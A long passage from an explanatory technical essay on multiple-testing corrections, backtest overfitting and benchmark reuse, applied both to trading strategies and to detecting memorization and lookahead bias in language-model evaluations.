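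Suppose the best of 20 candidates scores 69% on 100 items and the baseline scores 60%, and the errors of any two of these models have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the lead is then 4.9 points. If only this candidate had been tested, its 9-point lead would have a one-sided *p*-value of 0.03. The Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.66, while a calculation that allows for the correlation gives about 0.26, which is roughly what the Reality Check should give. To be significant at the 5% level, the best of the 20 would need a lead of about 13 points, compared with 8 for a single candidate.

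White's example used daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. He built 3,654 forecasting models from every combination of three out of 29 indicators, and tested them on 758 trading days between 1991 and 1994. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for a baseline that used only the average past return. This model had a *p*-value of 0.0036 when tested alone and 0.204 after the Reality Check. The correction was fairly mild for so many models because their forecasts were highly correlated.

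### Linked items and earlier tries

The resampling in step 4 treats the items as independent. If 15 problems come from the same exam, the tester should draw whole exams instead of single problems. If items are linked in time, such as forecasting questions about a continuing news story, the tester should draw blocks of consecutive items. White uses blocks of random length. After each item, the procedure picks an item at random with probability *q* and otherwise takes the next one in date order. Blocks average 1/*q* items, or ten items when *q* is 0.1.

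Longer blocks preserve more of the links but leave fewer separate blocks to draw from. Resampling whole exams is also unreliable when there are only one or two (see the previous section).

The correction also has to include every candidate tried, even those the tester doesn't report. Changing the prompt, temperature setting or rules for excluding items creates another candidate. A tester who runs 20 models with three prompts each has 60 candidates, and the resampling has to include all 60 sets of answers.

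White's method makes it fairly easy to keep such a record over time. A later researcher can continue a search without the earlier candidates' individual results, using only the test data, the baseline, the largest statistic so far, the largest recentered value in each resample, and the random seed that generated the resamples. The host of a public benchmark could store these and update the *p*-value after each submission. The *p*-value would not account for models that developers tested privately on the same items and never submitted.

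### Two improvements

Including many poor candidates reduces the power of the Reality Check. Recentering treats a model that scores 30 points below the baseline as equal to the baseline, so that model can produce the largest value in a resample even though it has no real chance of being the best. If the leading candidate is three standard errors above the baseline and the candidates' leads are independent, its corrected *p*-value is 0.03 with 20 candidates and rises to 0.13 when 80 poor candidates are added.

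Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) reduces this problem by limiting the influence of candidates that are clearly worse than the baseline. It also divides each lead by its standard error, which matters when some candidates resemble the baseline much more than others. Suppose a checkpoint differs from the baseline on nine of 100 items and is right on all nine. It leads by 9 points, or about three standard errors. A second model that beats the baseline on 25 items and loses to it on 15 leads by 10 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. White's original statistic is larger for the second model, although the evidence for the first is much stronger.

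Both tests address only whether the best candidate beats the baseline. A tester looking for memorization usually wants to know which of 20 models have a real post-cutoff drop. Romano and Wolf provide a stepwise method for this kind of problem:

1. Find the threshold that the largest recentered result exceeds in only 5% of resamples, and accept every candidate above it.
2. Remove those candidates and calculate the threshold again for the rest.
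3. Repeat until no more candidates pass.

With 20 independent candidates, the first threshold is 2.80 standard errors. If ten pass, the threshold for the other ten falls to 2.57, so a candidate at 2.7 is accepted in the second round. In large samples, the chance of wrongly accepting any candidate is at most 5%. To apply the method to drops in score between older and newer items, the tester resamples the two sets separately and uses each model's drop in place of its lead over a baseline.

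Testers don't need to program all this from scratch. The Python package arch has a module whose sources include the papers by White, Hansen, and Romano and Wolf, according to the package's *References* page.

### 7,846 trading rules and a later decade

A study of stock trading shows what such a correction can and cannot establish. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had reported in 1992 that 26 simple trading rules beat holding cash on the Dow Jones index of US shares between 1897 and 1986. One type of rule is to buy when the price rises above its recent average and sell when it falls below. But investors had been trying such rules for a century, and the popular ones may have caught on because they happened to do well on these same prices.

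To allow for this, Sullivan, Timmermann and White built a set of 7,846 trading rules from types that investors had used during the period, then ran the Reality Check on the best one (*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, 1999).

| Prices | Best rule's average return per year | *p*-value tested alone | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
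| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

Over the first 90 years, the best rule did better than luck in choosing among these rules can explain. Over the later decade, the best of the 7,846 rules would have looked convincing if tested alone, but trying so many rules often produces a result that good by chance.

The best rule changed between the two periods. The rule that did best up to 1986, based on a five-day average, returned only 2.8% a year in the next ten years, with a *p*-value of 0.322. An investor in 1986 couldn't have known which rule would do best afterward, so Sullivan and colleagues also tested a strategy that each day followed whichever rule had earned the most so far. It returned 14.9% a year over the full century but only 2.8% from 1987 to 1996, and it lost money on the S&P 500 futures.

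They consider whether the crash of October 1987 made the later decade unusual, but say that leaving out that year did not change the conclusion. Cheaper computing and trading may instead have removed the patterns from the market. The early profits may also have been hard to collect. The winning rule for the full century traded about 63 times a year, and acting on each signal one day later cut the best available return from 17.2% to 7.8%.

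A result can survive a strict correction and still not carry over to a new period. The correction rules out luck in the selection, but the result may depend on something real in the old data that is absent from the new data. In finance, this might be a market pattern that has disappeared. For a language model, it might be a set of benchmark answers the model memorized.

### Searching for the date with the largest drop

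Trying many dates for one model is data snooping too. Suppose a model's accuracy never changes, and a tester looks for a drop after the first quarter, half and three quarters of the items. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive across the three tests is about 12%, slightly less than if they were independent, because they use the same items. A tester could search this way with the three measured and stated cutoffs for Llama 3.3 70B, which range from mid-2021 to December 2023.

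The error grows as the tester tries more dates. If the tester searches every date in the middle 70% of a long series, the one-sided threshold rises from 1.645 to about 2.7 standard errors. With a standard error of 6.8 points, as in the previous section's example, a drop would have to reach about 18 points, instead of 11, to be significant.

Economists face the same choice when they divide a series for an out-of-sample test. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, show that choosing the dividing date after seeing the results can more than triple the false positive rate of standard tests, for example from a nominal 5% to more than 15%. In the 2012 version, they add that false positives are most likely when the test period is short. They propose a test that accounts for the search over dates, and show that conclusions about whether stock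 returns and inflation are predictable can depend on the date chosen.

In a temporal holdout, searching for the date with the largest raw drop in score tends to pick one near the end of the series, where few newer items are left and chance affects their score the most. Dividing each drop by its standard error reduces this tendency.

A tester can also try comparing three, six and twelve months of items on each side of the cutoff, then report whichever length gives the clearest result. Fixing one arbitrary length in advance is not ideal either, because Inoue and Rossi show that relying on a single window can miss real predictive ability. Their tests, which they apply to models of exchange rates, evaluate forecasts over a wide range of window sizes together.

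For a search over dates, the tester can make a similar correction by shuffling:

1. Calculate the drop at every date in the search range, divide each by its standard error, and record the largest.
2. Shuffle the dates among the items at random, moving items from the same contest together, and find the largest drop again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a drop at least as large as the real one.

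Shuffling removes any trend in difficulty, so it assumes there is none. If contests are getting harder, the tester can instead shuffle the differences between the model's results and a clean model's. This helps only if the trend affects both models equally.

Testers don't need to correct for dates if they fix the date in advance from the developer's documents, as recommended earlier. If the documents leave some doubt, a short range chosen in advance needs a smaller correction than a search over several years. Plotting the drop at every date is still useful, because readers can see whether the result depends on the chosen one. A search can still detect a real drop after correction. White notes that tests for a change at an unknown date gain power as the data grow, even though the number of possible dates grows too.

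### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also happen before the public sees any results. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each competing model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the platform let a small group of developers test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

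In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The expected maximum of ten normally distributed scores is 1.54 standard deviations above their average, so a 100-point gain would imply a standard deviation of about 65 points. If much of that spread reflects real differences between the variants, the gain is not all luck, because picking the highest-scoring variant also picks a better model.

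The experiments on the live platform are therefore more informative. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that submitting several variants can improve a developer's ranking even when the underlying models are identical, in which case the gain must be due to chance.

The platform's operators disputed the paper, arguing that all developers were welcome to submit models for testing and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of favoritism, but equal access doesn't remove the statistical problem. If every developer reported the best of ten variants, all the scores would be too high, and those with the noisiest results would gain the most. The platform could correct for this by publishing the scores of all the variants, or by scoring the chosen variant only on votes collected after it was chosen.

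### Memorization shared by every candidate

None of these corrections removes memorization. Suppose 20 checkpoints come from the first section's example model, whose recall raises its score on older items from 60% to 80%. A clean baseline of equal skill scores 60%. With a few hundred items, the Reality Check will correctly show that the best checkpoint's lead is not luck, but the lead comes entirely from recall. The test resamples the same older items, so every resample includes memorized answers.

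If the baseline has memorized the same share of the items, the lead disappears. The comparison between the models is then fair, but all their scores are still 20 points too high. Lookahead bias in a backtest works the same way. Hundreds of trading strategies based on one language model's forecasts may all do well because the model has memorized the prices, and correcting for the number of strategies will leave most of that success in place. Two other tools from finance, the probability of backtest overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio, have the same limitation.

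Picking the best of many scores favors lucky ones, even on newer items, and this bias grows each time someone reuses the items. If a developer tries 20 checkpoints on the same 100 newer items and reports the best score, that score can be up to nine points too high even though none of the items were in the training data.

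## Judging how far repeated testing has overfitted a benchmark

The corrections in the previous section test whether the best of many results is better than luck would produce. A related question is whether the model that scores best on a benchmark is still likely to do well on other items. In finance, backtest overfitting means choosing a method by its past performance until that performance no longer predicts the future. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of strategies is enough to produce an impressive backtest. Investors usually can't judge how overfitted a backtest is, the paper adds, because analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried.

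### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate how often the winner on one part of the data falls into the bottom half of the ranking on the rest. Their method needs only a table of results, so it also works for benchmarks:

1. Make a table with a column for each model tried and a row for each item.
2. Divide the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping items from the same source together.
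3. Take half of the blocks and find the model with the highest score on them.
4. Find that model's rank on the other half.
5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ranks below the median.

Suppose four models each answer four blocks of 100 items:

| Model | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
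|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 62% | 66% | 61% | 66.0% |
| B | 61% | 70% | 60% | 64% | 63.8% |
| C | 62% | 59% | 68% | 60% | 62.3% |
| D | 60% | 63% | 59% | 66% | 62.0% |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks:

| Blocks used to choose | Winner and its score | Winner's score on the other blocks | Rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 68.5% | 63.5% | Second |
| 1 and 3 | A, 70.5% | 61.5% | Third |
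| 1 and 4 | A, 68.0% | 64.0% | Second |
| 2 and 3 | B, 65.0% | 62.5% | Third |
| 2 and 4 | B, 67.0% | 60.5% | Third |
| 3 and 4 | C, 64.0% | 60.5% | Fourth |

The winner ranks in the bottom half four times out of six, so the estimate is 67%. Winners average 67.2% on the blocks used to choose them and 62.1% on the others. The average model scores 63.5%, so choosing the winner was slightly worse than choosing at random.

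If all the models were equally good, the winner would rank in the bottom half about 50% of the time. An estimate near 50% therefore means the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these models. Bailey and colleagues suggest treating any estimate above 5% as a warning.

They tested the method on simulated trading strategies and measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. Each simulation had 100 strategies and 1,000 days of returns, and 99 of the strategies had a ratio of zero. When the remaining strategy had an annual ratio of 1, the estimated probability of overfitting was 70–80%. When it had a ratio of 2, the probability was 10–20%. Doubling the number of days in the first case lowered the probability to 40–50%, because a longer record makes it easier to recognize the one good strategy.

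They recommend 16 blocks, which can be halved in 12,870 ways, and use that number to calculate a standard error of less than half a percentage point. This is much too small, because all the splits reuse the same data, and dividing a benchmark's items in more ways doesn't add any items.

The estimate also depends on which models are in the table. Leaving out failed attempts distorts it, and adding very weak models makes the winner's rank look better than it should. If ten excellent models have almost the same ability, the estimate will be high even though any of them would be a good choice. It is therefore worth reporting both how often the winner's rank falls on the other blocks and how many points it loses there.

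### Why older blocks cannot reveal memorization

Suppose we add the first section's example model to the table as E, with recall raising its score from 60% to 80% on every block. E ranks first on every pair of blocks and on the remaining pair each time, so the estimated probability of overfitting is zero. But on newer items of the same difficulty, E scores 60%, which puts it last if the other four models keep their averages.

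Shuffling the older items spreads the memorized ones across all the blocks, so recall raises E's score on both halves. Keeping the blocks in date order doesn't help if every block is older than the training cutoff. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge the same limits in finance, where their method can't detect that a backtest used information from the future or that a strategy depends on market conditions that lasted throughout the data.

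The previous section's check for separating luck from memorization also works with ranks, if the newer items postdate every model's training data. A model that won by luck will tend to fall in rank on the other older blocks, whereas E drops only on the newer items. Ranks are more useful than raw scores here because harder items lower every model's score but don't necessarily change the order. The order can still change if the newer items suit some models better than others.

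### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio examines the winning strategy's performance instead of its rank. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for choosing the best of many strategies and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The formula is

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃ × SR + ¼(*g*₄ − 1) × SR²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

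SR₀ = (expected maximum of *N* tries, in standard deviations) × (standard deviation of the ratios across the tries).

| Term | Meaning for a trading strategy | Counterpart for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SR | The winner's Sharpe ratio per period | The winner's accuracy |
| SR₀ | The best ratio expected by luck if no strategy has skill | The best accuracy expected by luck if all models are equal |
| *T* | Number of returns | Number of items |
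| *N* | Number of strategies tried | Number of models, prompts and settings tried |
| *g*₃ | Skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains | None needed |
| *g*₄ | Kurtosis, which is higher when extreme returns are more common and is 3 for a normal distribution | None needed |

Suppose the best of 20 strategies has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.10 over 1,000 days, or about 1.6 a year, and the 20 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.03. The expected maximum of 20 tries is 1.87 standard deviations, so SR₀ is 0.056. With normally distributed returns, the deflated ratio is 0.92. Ignoring the other 19 tries would give 0.999. If the returns also had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated ratio would fall to 0.89, because occasional large losses make the average return less certain.

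The result of *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, a function in the Python package fynance, is better understood as one minus a *p*-value than as the probability that the strategy's advantage survives the correction, which is how the documentation describes it. A result of 0.92 doesn't mean that the strategy has a 92% chance of being good.

The correction for repeated tries also works for accuracy, but it doesn't need the terms for skewness and kurtosis. When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error can be calculated from the accuracy and the number of items. Suppose the best of 20 checkpoints scores 75% on 100 items, and the 20 average 60%. In the previous section, the expected best score from luck alone was 69.1%, and the standard error was 4.9 points. The deflated result is Φ[(75 − 69.1)/4.9], or 0.89.

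The deflated test is stricter than the exact calculation for independent checkpoints, which gives the best of 20 equally capable checkpoints only about a 2% chance of reaching 75%. The deflated test requires the winner to score well above the best score expected by luck. It can also lead evaluators to mistake skill for luck, because the spread among the checkpoints' scores includes real differences in ability.

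### How published trading results fared later

The best evidence on whether selected results last comes from following them into later years. McLean and Pontiff did this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) for 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to future share returns. For most characteristics, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and short-selling the fifth with the lowest.

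During the original studies' sample periods, these portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month. McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor's later returns with its returns in that period. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, a gap that averaged 56 months, and 58% lower after publication.

McLean and Pontiff argue that the 26% decline is an upper limit on the average effect of overfitting and other statistical biases, because some investors probably learned of the findings before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who acted on the published research. If many people buy the shares that a study recommends, prices rise and later buyers earn less, so a predictor can lose its value even if the original result was real.

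Several other findings support this explanation. Returns fell more for portfolios of shares that were easy and cheap to trade, and trading volume rose after publication. The decline also remained after McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general trend over time. However, publication dates can't cleanly separate the causes, since investors may discover a pattern years before or after a journal publishes it.

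Investors who use a published predictor reduce its returns, whereas developers who train on a published benchmark raise its scores. In both cases, the original result can become a poor guide after publication, even if the original study contained no mistakes.

In *All that glitters is not gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written and backtested on the online platform Quantopian. Each algorithm could be checked against at least six months of later market data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

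This alone doesn't prove overfitting, because six months is too short to measure performance precisely. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of skill would predict it poorly. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose users had run more backtests, which is a more direct sign of overfitting. Users may also have run more backtests on weaker ideas, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap was larger.

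### New photographs for old image benchmarks

Repeated testing seems to have done much less harm in image recognition. Researchers had tuned their models for almost a decade on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew the images from the original sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could.

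| Benchmark and model | Original test set | New test set | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 to 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 to 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test, but the order of the models barely changed. The better models tended to lose less, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused the falls. Each point gained on the original test came with an average gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

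Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to slightly harder images. To check how much image selection mattered, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test. All had correct labels, but they differed in how readily human workers had matched the images to those labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least readily matched images and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most readily matched ones. A seemingly minor choice about how to select images can thus create or remove a drop of more than ten points.

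The experiment doesn't completely rule out overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking would have stayed the same. To detect this, they would have needed a second test set drawn randomly from the same pool as the first.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Contests on the platform Kaggle usually provide such a second set. Kaggle divides a contest's test items into a public part and a private part. Participants see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 classification contests.

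In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points and about as likely to be positive as negative. Five contests had larger gaps, but four of them had very little independent test data and the fifth hadn't divided its items randomly. Among the top 10% of entries in the four most popular contests, the two scores differed by about one point at most, even though one of these contests received more than 35,000 entries.

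A finer statistical test found more differences between public and private scores than chance should produce, especially among the best entries. Mild overfitting is therefore likely, but it had little practical effect in these contests. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to guard against overfitting, far more than most temporal holdouts have. They didn't analyze changes in rank, because many entries with nearly equal scores can change places by chance.

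These results are also limited in what they can show about newer material because the data were divided randomly. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) cites the M5 forecasting contest as a classic case of drastic shifts between the public and private leaderboards. The contest's private scores covered a later four-week period of sales, so the shifts could reflect changes over time as well as any overfitting to the public scores.

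### What changes when a model learns from the open web

The ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images, and Kaggle withheld its test answers. Developers could use test scores to choose settings, but the models normally didn't train on the test answers, so they couldn't recall them. A single score carries little information about any one item, so developers have to make many comparisons before they can exploit the test.

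The results from ImageNet and Kaggle are good evidence that reusing a large, private test set often does little harm, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when the test items are in the training data. A language model trained on the web may have seen the question, the correct answer and a worked explanation, so one training run can distort a benchmark's results more than thousands of reported scores can. Training on test items can also change how models rank, because developers collect different data at different times.

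### How newer items wear out

Newer test items become less useful as later models train on them and as testers reuse them to compare models and prompts. Keeping the items private prevents models from training on them, but each reported score still reveals a little about the answers. By 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

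Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how scores alone can reveal hidden answers. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half of the sets will score above 50% by luck. The participant then combines those above-50% sets into a final submission by taking their most common answer to each question. This submission should score about 61% on the test, although the participant has no skill and would score 50% on any other questions.

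The gain from an attack that submits random answers grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions. The attack doesn't work on open-ended questions, since random answers to those are almost always wrong, though choosing among many real models can still overfit such a test.

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the leaderboard shows a participant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a sufficient margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. In the version meant for practical use, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores.

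Suppose a new model, tested on 400 items, solves 20 that the previous best model failed and fails 10 that the previous best solved. Its lead is 2.5 points, more than the standard error of about 1.4, so the leaderboard shows the new score. If it had failed 16 instead of 10, its lead would be 1 point, less than the standard error of 1.5, and the participant would learn only that the improvement was too small.

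When Blum and Hardt applied this rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed. Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary research practice may work similarly. Researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements ignore many of the small, lucky ones. This could help explain why Recht and colleagues found so little overfitting from years of reuse.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which uses another way to limit how much an analyst learns about the held-out data. The analyst works freely on a training set and sends each result to a program that has access to the held-out data. If the results on the two sets are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ by too much, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The number of safe queries can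 grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often, because the program can return only a limited number of these noisy results.

For a language model, the older items could stand in for the training set and the newer items for the held-out data. But memorization would make the two scores differ almost every time, quickly using up the budget. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that both sets come from the same source, which is doubtful when they date from different years.

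Both methods work best with large test sets. The Ladder's guaranteed error is proportional to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). With *n* = 100 items and *k* = 1,000 submissions, this is 0.41 before the constant factor, so the guarantee is of little use. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples. With only 50 or 100 newer items, it is safer to choose the models and prompts on other data, run the final test once, and collect new items for the next round.

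## Testing on older material when little has appeared since the cutoff

Collecting new items for another round takes time, and a financial backtest takes longer than most tests. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years has a standard error of roughly 1/√*T*. If a strategy's true ratio is 1, an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero requires about 7.8 years of returns (2.80²). A model released in 2026 has at most some months of market data after its cutoff. There are decades of data from before the cutoff, but the model may have been trained on accounts of what happened then.

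### What models remember about markets

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) describes a direct test of this knowledge by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), who asked GPT-4o for past closing values of the S&P 500 share index. The model's errors were below 1% for dates within its training period and far larger for later dates. According to Gao and colleagues, neither instructions nor masking (hiding details such as company names) prevented this recall.

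A model that can recall prices doesn't necessarily use them when it trades. To test this, Benhenda had trading agents manage a portfolio of five large US technology stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Simply holding the stocks earned about 25% in each period. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from holding the stocks, in percentage points.

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
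|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Agent using Pitinf-Large, a point-in-time model | 6.0 | 7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying the shares that had recently done worst | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The first two agents lost most or all of their lead in 2024, as we would expect from lookahead bias. But the random strategy, which has no memory, also did 10 points worse, so the change in the market could explain much of the fall. Two half-years and five shares are too little evidence to separate the causes. The result also favors the Pitinf models, which are proprietary and sold by their vendor for backtesting. Benhenda calls the work a proof of concept and recommends using at least 20–30 shares and four periods.

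### A query with only a company and a date

Instead of comparing periods, Gao and colleagues look for lookahead bias within the training period. If a model's forecasts are better for the dates it remembers, memory has probably helped. The June 2026 version of their paper applies the idea to Llama 3.3 70B and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023:

1. Show the model a headline and ask whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. Record the answer as a signal of 1, 0 or −1.
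2. In a separate query, give only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the next trading date. Ask whether the price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option.
3. Read the probabilities of the three answers. The recall score is *R* = *P*(up) + *P*(down).
4. Check that the recalled direction, *P*(up) − *P*(down), is related to the actual return.
5. Fit the regression below, and repeat the whole procedure on dates after the cutoff.

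return = *a* + *b* × signal + *c* × *R* + *d* × (signal × *R*)

The regression also adjusts for each company's average return and each day's market movement. If *d* is positive, the signal predicts returns better on days the model seems to have memorized.

Kodak is an extreme example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. A backtest that included the headline would have counted the model's prediction as a good forecast, even though the model could make it without the headline.

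Most days are less memorable. When the recalled direction went from neutral to a fully confident "up", the actual return was only 0.26 percentage points higher on average. Half of the daily moves in the sample were larger than about 1%, so perfect recall would have produced a much bigger difference. A high recall score evidently means that the model gives an answer, but the answer is often wrong.

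Gao and colleagues also ran the test on 106,994 earnings calls. The model read part of each transcript and predicted the company's investment two quarters later, as a percentage of its assets.

| In percentage points | Share returns | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the signal when *R* = 0 | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Extra effect when *R* = 1 | 0.162 | 0.512 |
| Extra effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in *R* | 0.067 | 0.065 |
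| The same, as a share of the signal's overall effect | 32% | 12% |
| Average value of *R* | 0.414 | 0.028 |

The extra effect is statistically significant in both cases, clearly for returns (*t* = 3.64) and barely for investment (*t* = 2.01). The 12% for investment overstates the problem, because the average recall score there is only 0.028. At that score, recall adds about 0.014 points to the signal's average effect, or 3% of it. The same calculation gives 32% for share returns.

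For the 2024 headlines, which came after the model's cutoff, the recall score averages about seven millionths. The interaction *d* is no longer significant, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation that memory caused the earlier interaction. The drop in the scores is good evidence that they reflect training. The regression adds almost no further evidence, because the 2024 scores vary too little to reveal an interaction. The standard error of *d* in 2024 is about 9,600, so the test could not have detected an effect of 0.162.

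The headline signal's effect on returns was about twice as large in 2024, after the cutoff, as in the training period (0.436 points against 0.209), so a plain before-and-after comparison would have shown no lookahead bias. For investment, the recalled direction still predicted the outcome after the cutoff (*t* = 2.98), although the model had nothing to recall. The tiny differences in its answers must have reflected something else about the companies.

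### What the recall test assumes

The test relies on a simple model of how memory enters a forecast:

forecast = honest forecast + *g* × *R* × surprise.

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the text. *g*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of what the model remembers gets into its forecast. Gao and colleagues assume that the recall score is unrelated to both the honest forecast and the surprise, and that surprises are equally variable at every level of recall.

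The Kodak case shows why these assumptions are doubtful. Big news gets more coverage, and more coverage makes a day easier for the model to recall. The signal records whether news is good but not how good. Among "good" headlines, those about bigger news would then have both larger price rises and higher recall scores, so *d* could be positive even if memory played no part in the forecast. Adding the model's confidence in its reading of the headline left *d* unchanged, which rules out a similar explanation but not this one. A better check would use each company's average recall score from before the cutoff in the 2024 regression, since that average still varies between companies.

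The test can also miss lookahead bias. Let *k* be the variance of the surprise divided by the variance of the honest forecast, and let *x* = *g* × *R*. Under the same model, the slope of the outcome on the forecast is

slope = (1 + *kx*) / (1 + *kx*²).

Daily share returns are mostly surprise, so suppose *k* is 100. The slope is 1 with no recall, 5.5 when *x* is 0.1, 2.0 when *x* is 0.5, and 1 again when recall is perfect. Because the slope rises and then falls, *d* can be close to zero or negative despite heavy contamination if most remembered days have high values of *x*. Gao and colleagues therefore require that the slope rise with recall, and suggest checking this by estimating the slope separately for low, medium and high scores.

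A clearly positive *d* is thus a warning of memorization, but a result near zero doesn't rule it out. The test also doesn't estimate *g*, so it can't be used to correct an inflated backtest. It takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities of three answers, which open models and some commercial services provide. Where these are missing, the tester can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as Jia did.

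### Telling the model to forget

The easiest way to imitate an earlier cutoff is to prompt the model to answer as if it had one. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three kinds of knowledge with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. An answer counted as a success if it changed to fit the earlier date.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
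| Word meanings | What is "TikTok", with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games by a year. The models mostly answered 2021. Forecasting is much more like this third kind of question than the first, because its prompts also don't mention the later event the model has to ignore.

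Models trained to reason at length did better on these questions: DeepSeek-R1 scored about 71% and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. But each question had only two possible answers, one for the real cutoff and one for the imagined one. A model that still knows the outcome can succeed by working out which answer the questioner wants, and a real forecast has no such clue.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured leakage, a model's use of information from after the imagined cutoff. One task was to forecast a large technology company's share price one year ahead. They counted only prices the model could recall when asked directly, and treated a forecast within 3% of the true price as leaked. They also measured how far the forecasts were from human analysts' forecasts, to catch models that avoided leakage by giving absurd answers.

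| Model | Leakage, given only the imagined date | Leakage, also told not to use later information | Average distance from analysts, before and after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 7% | $72, $491 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 44% | $66, $84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 6% | $78, $85 |

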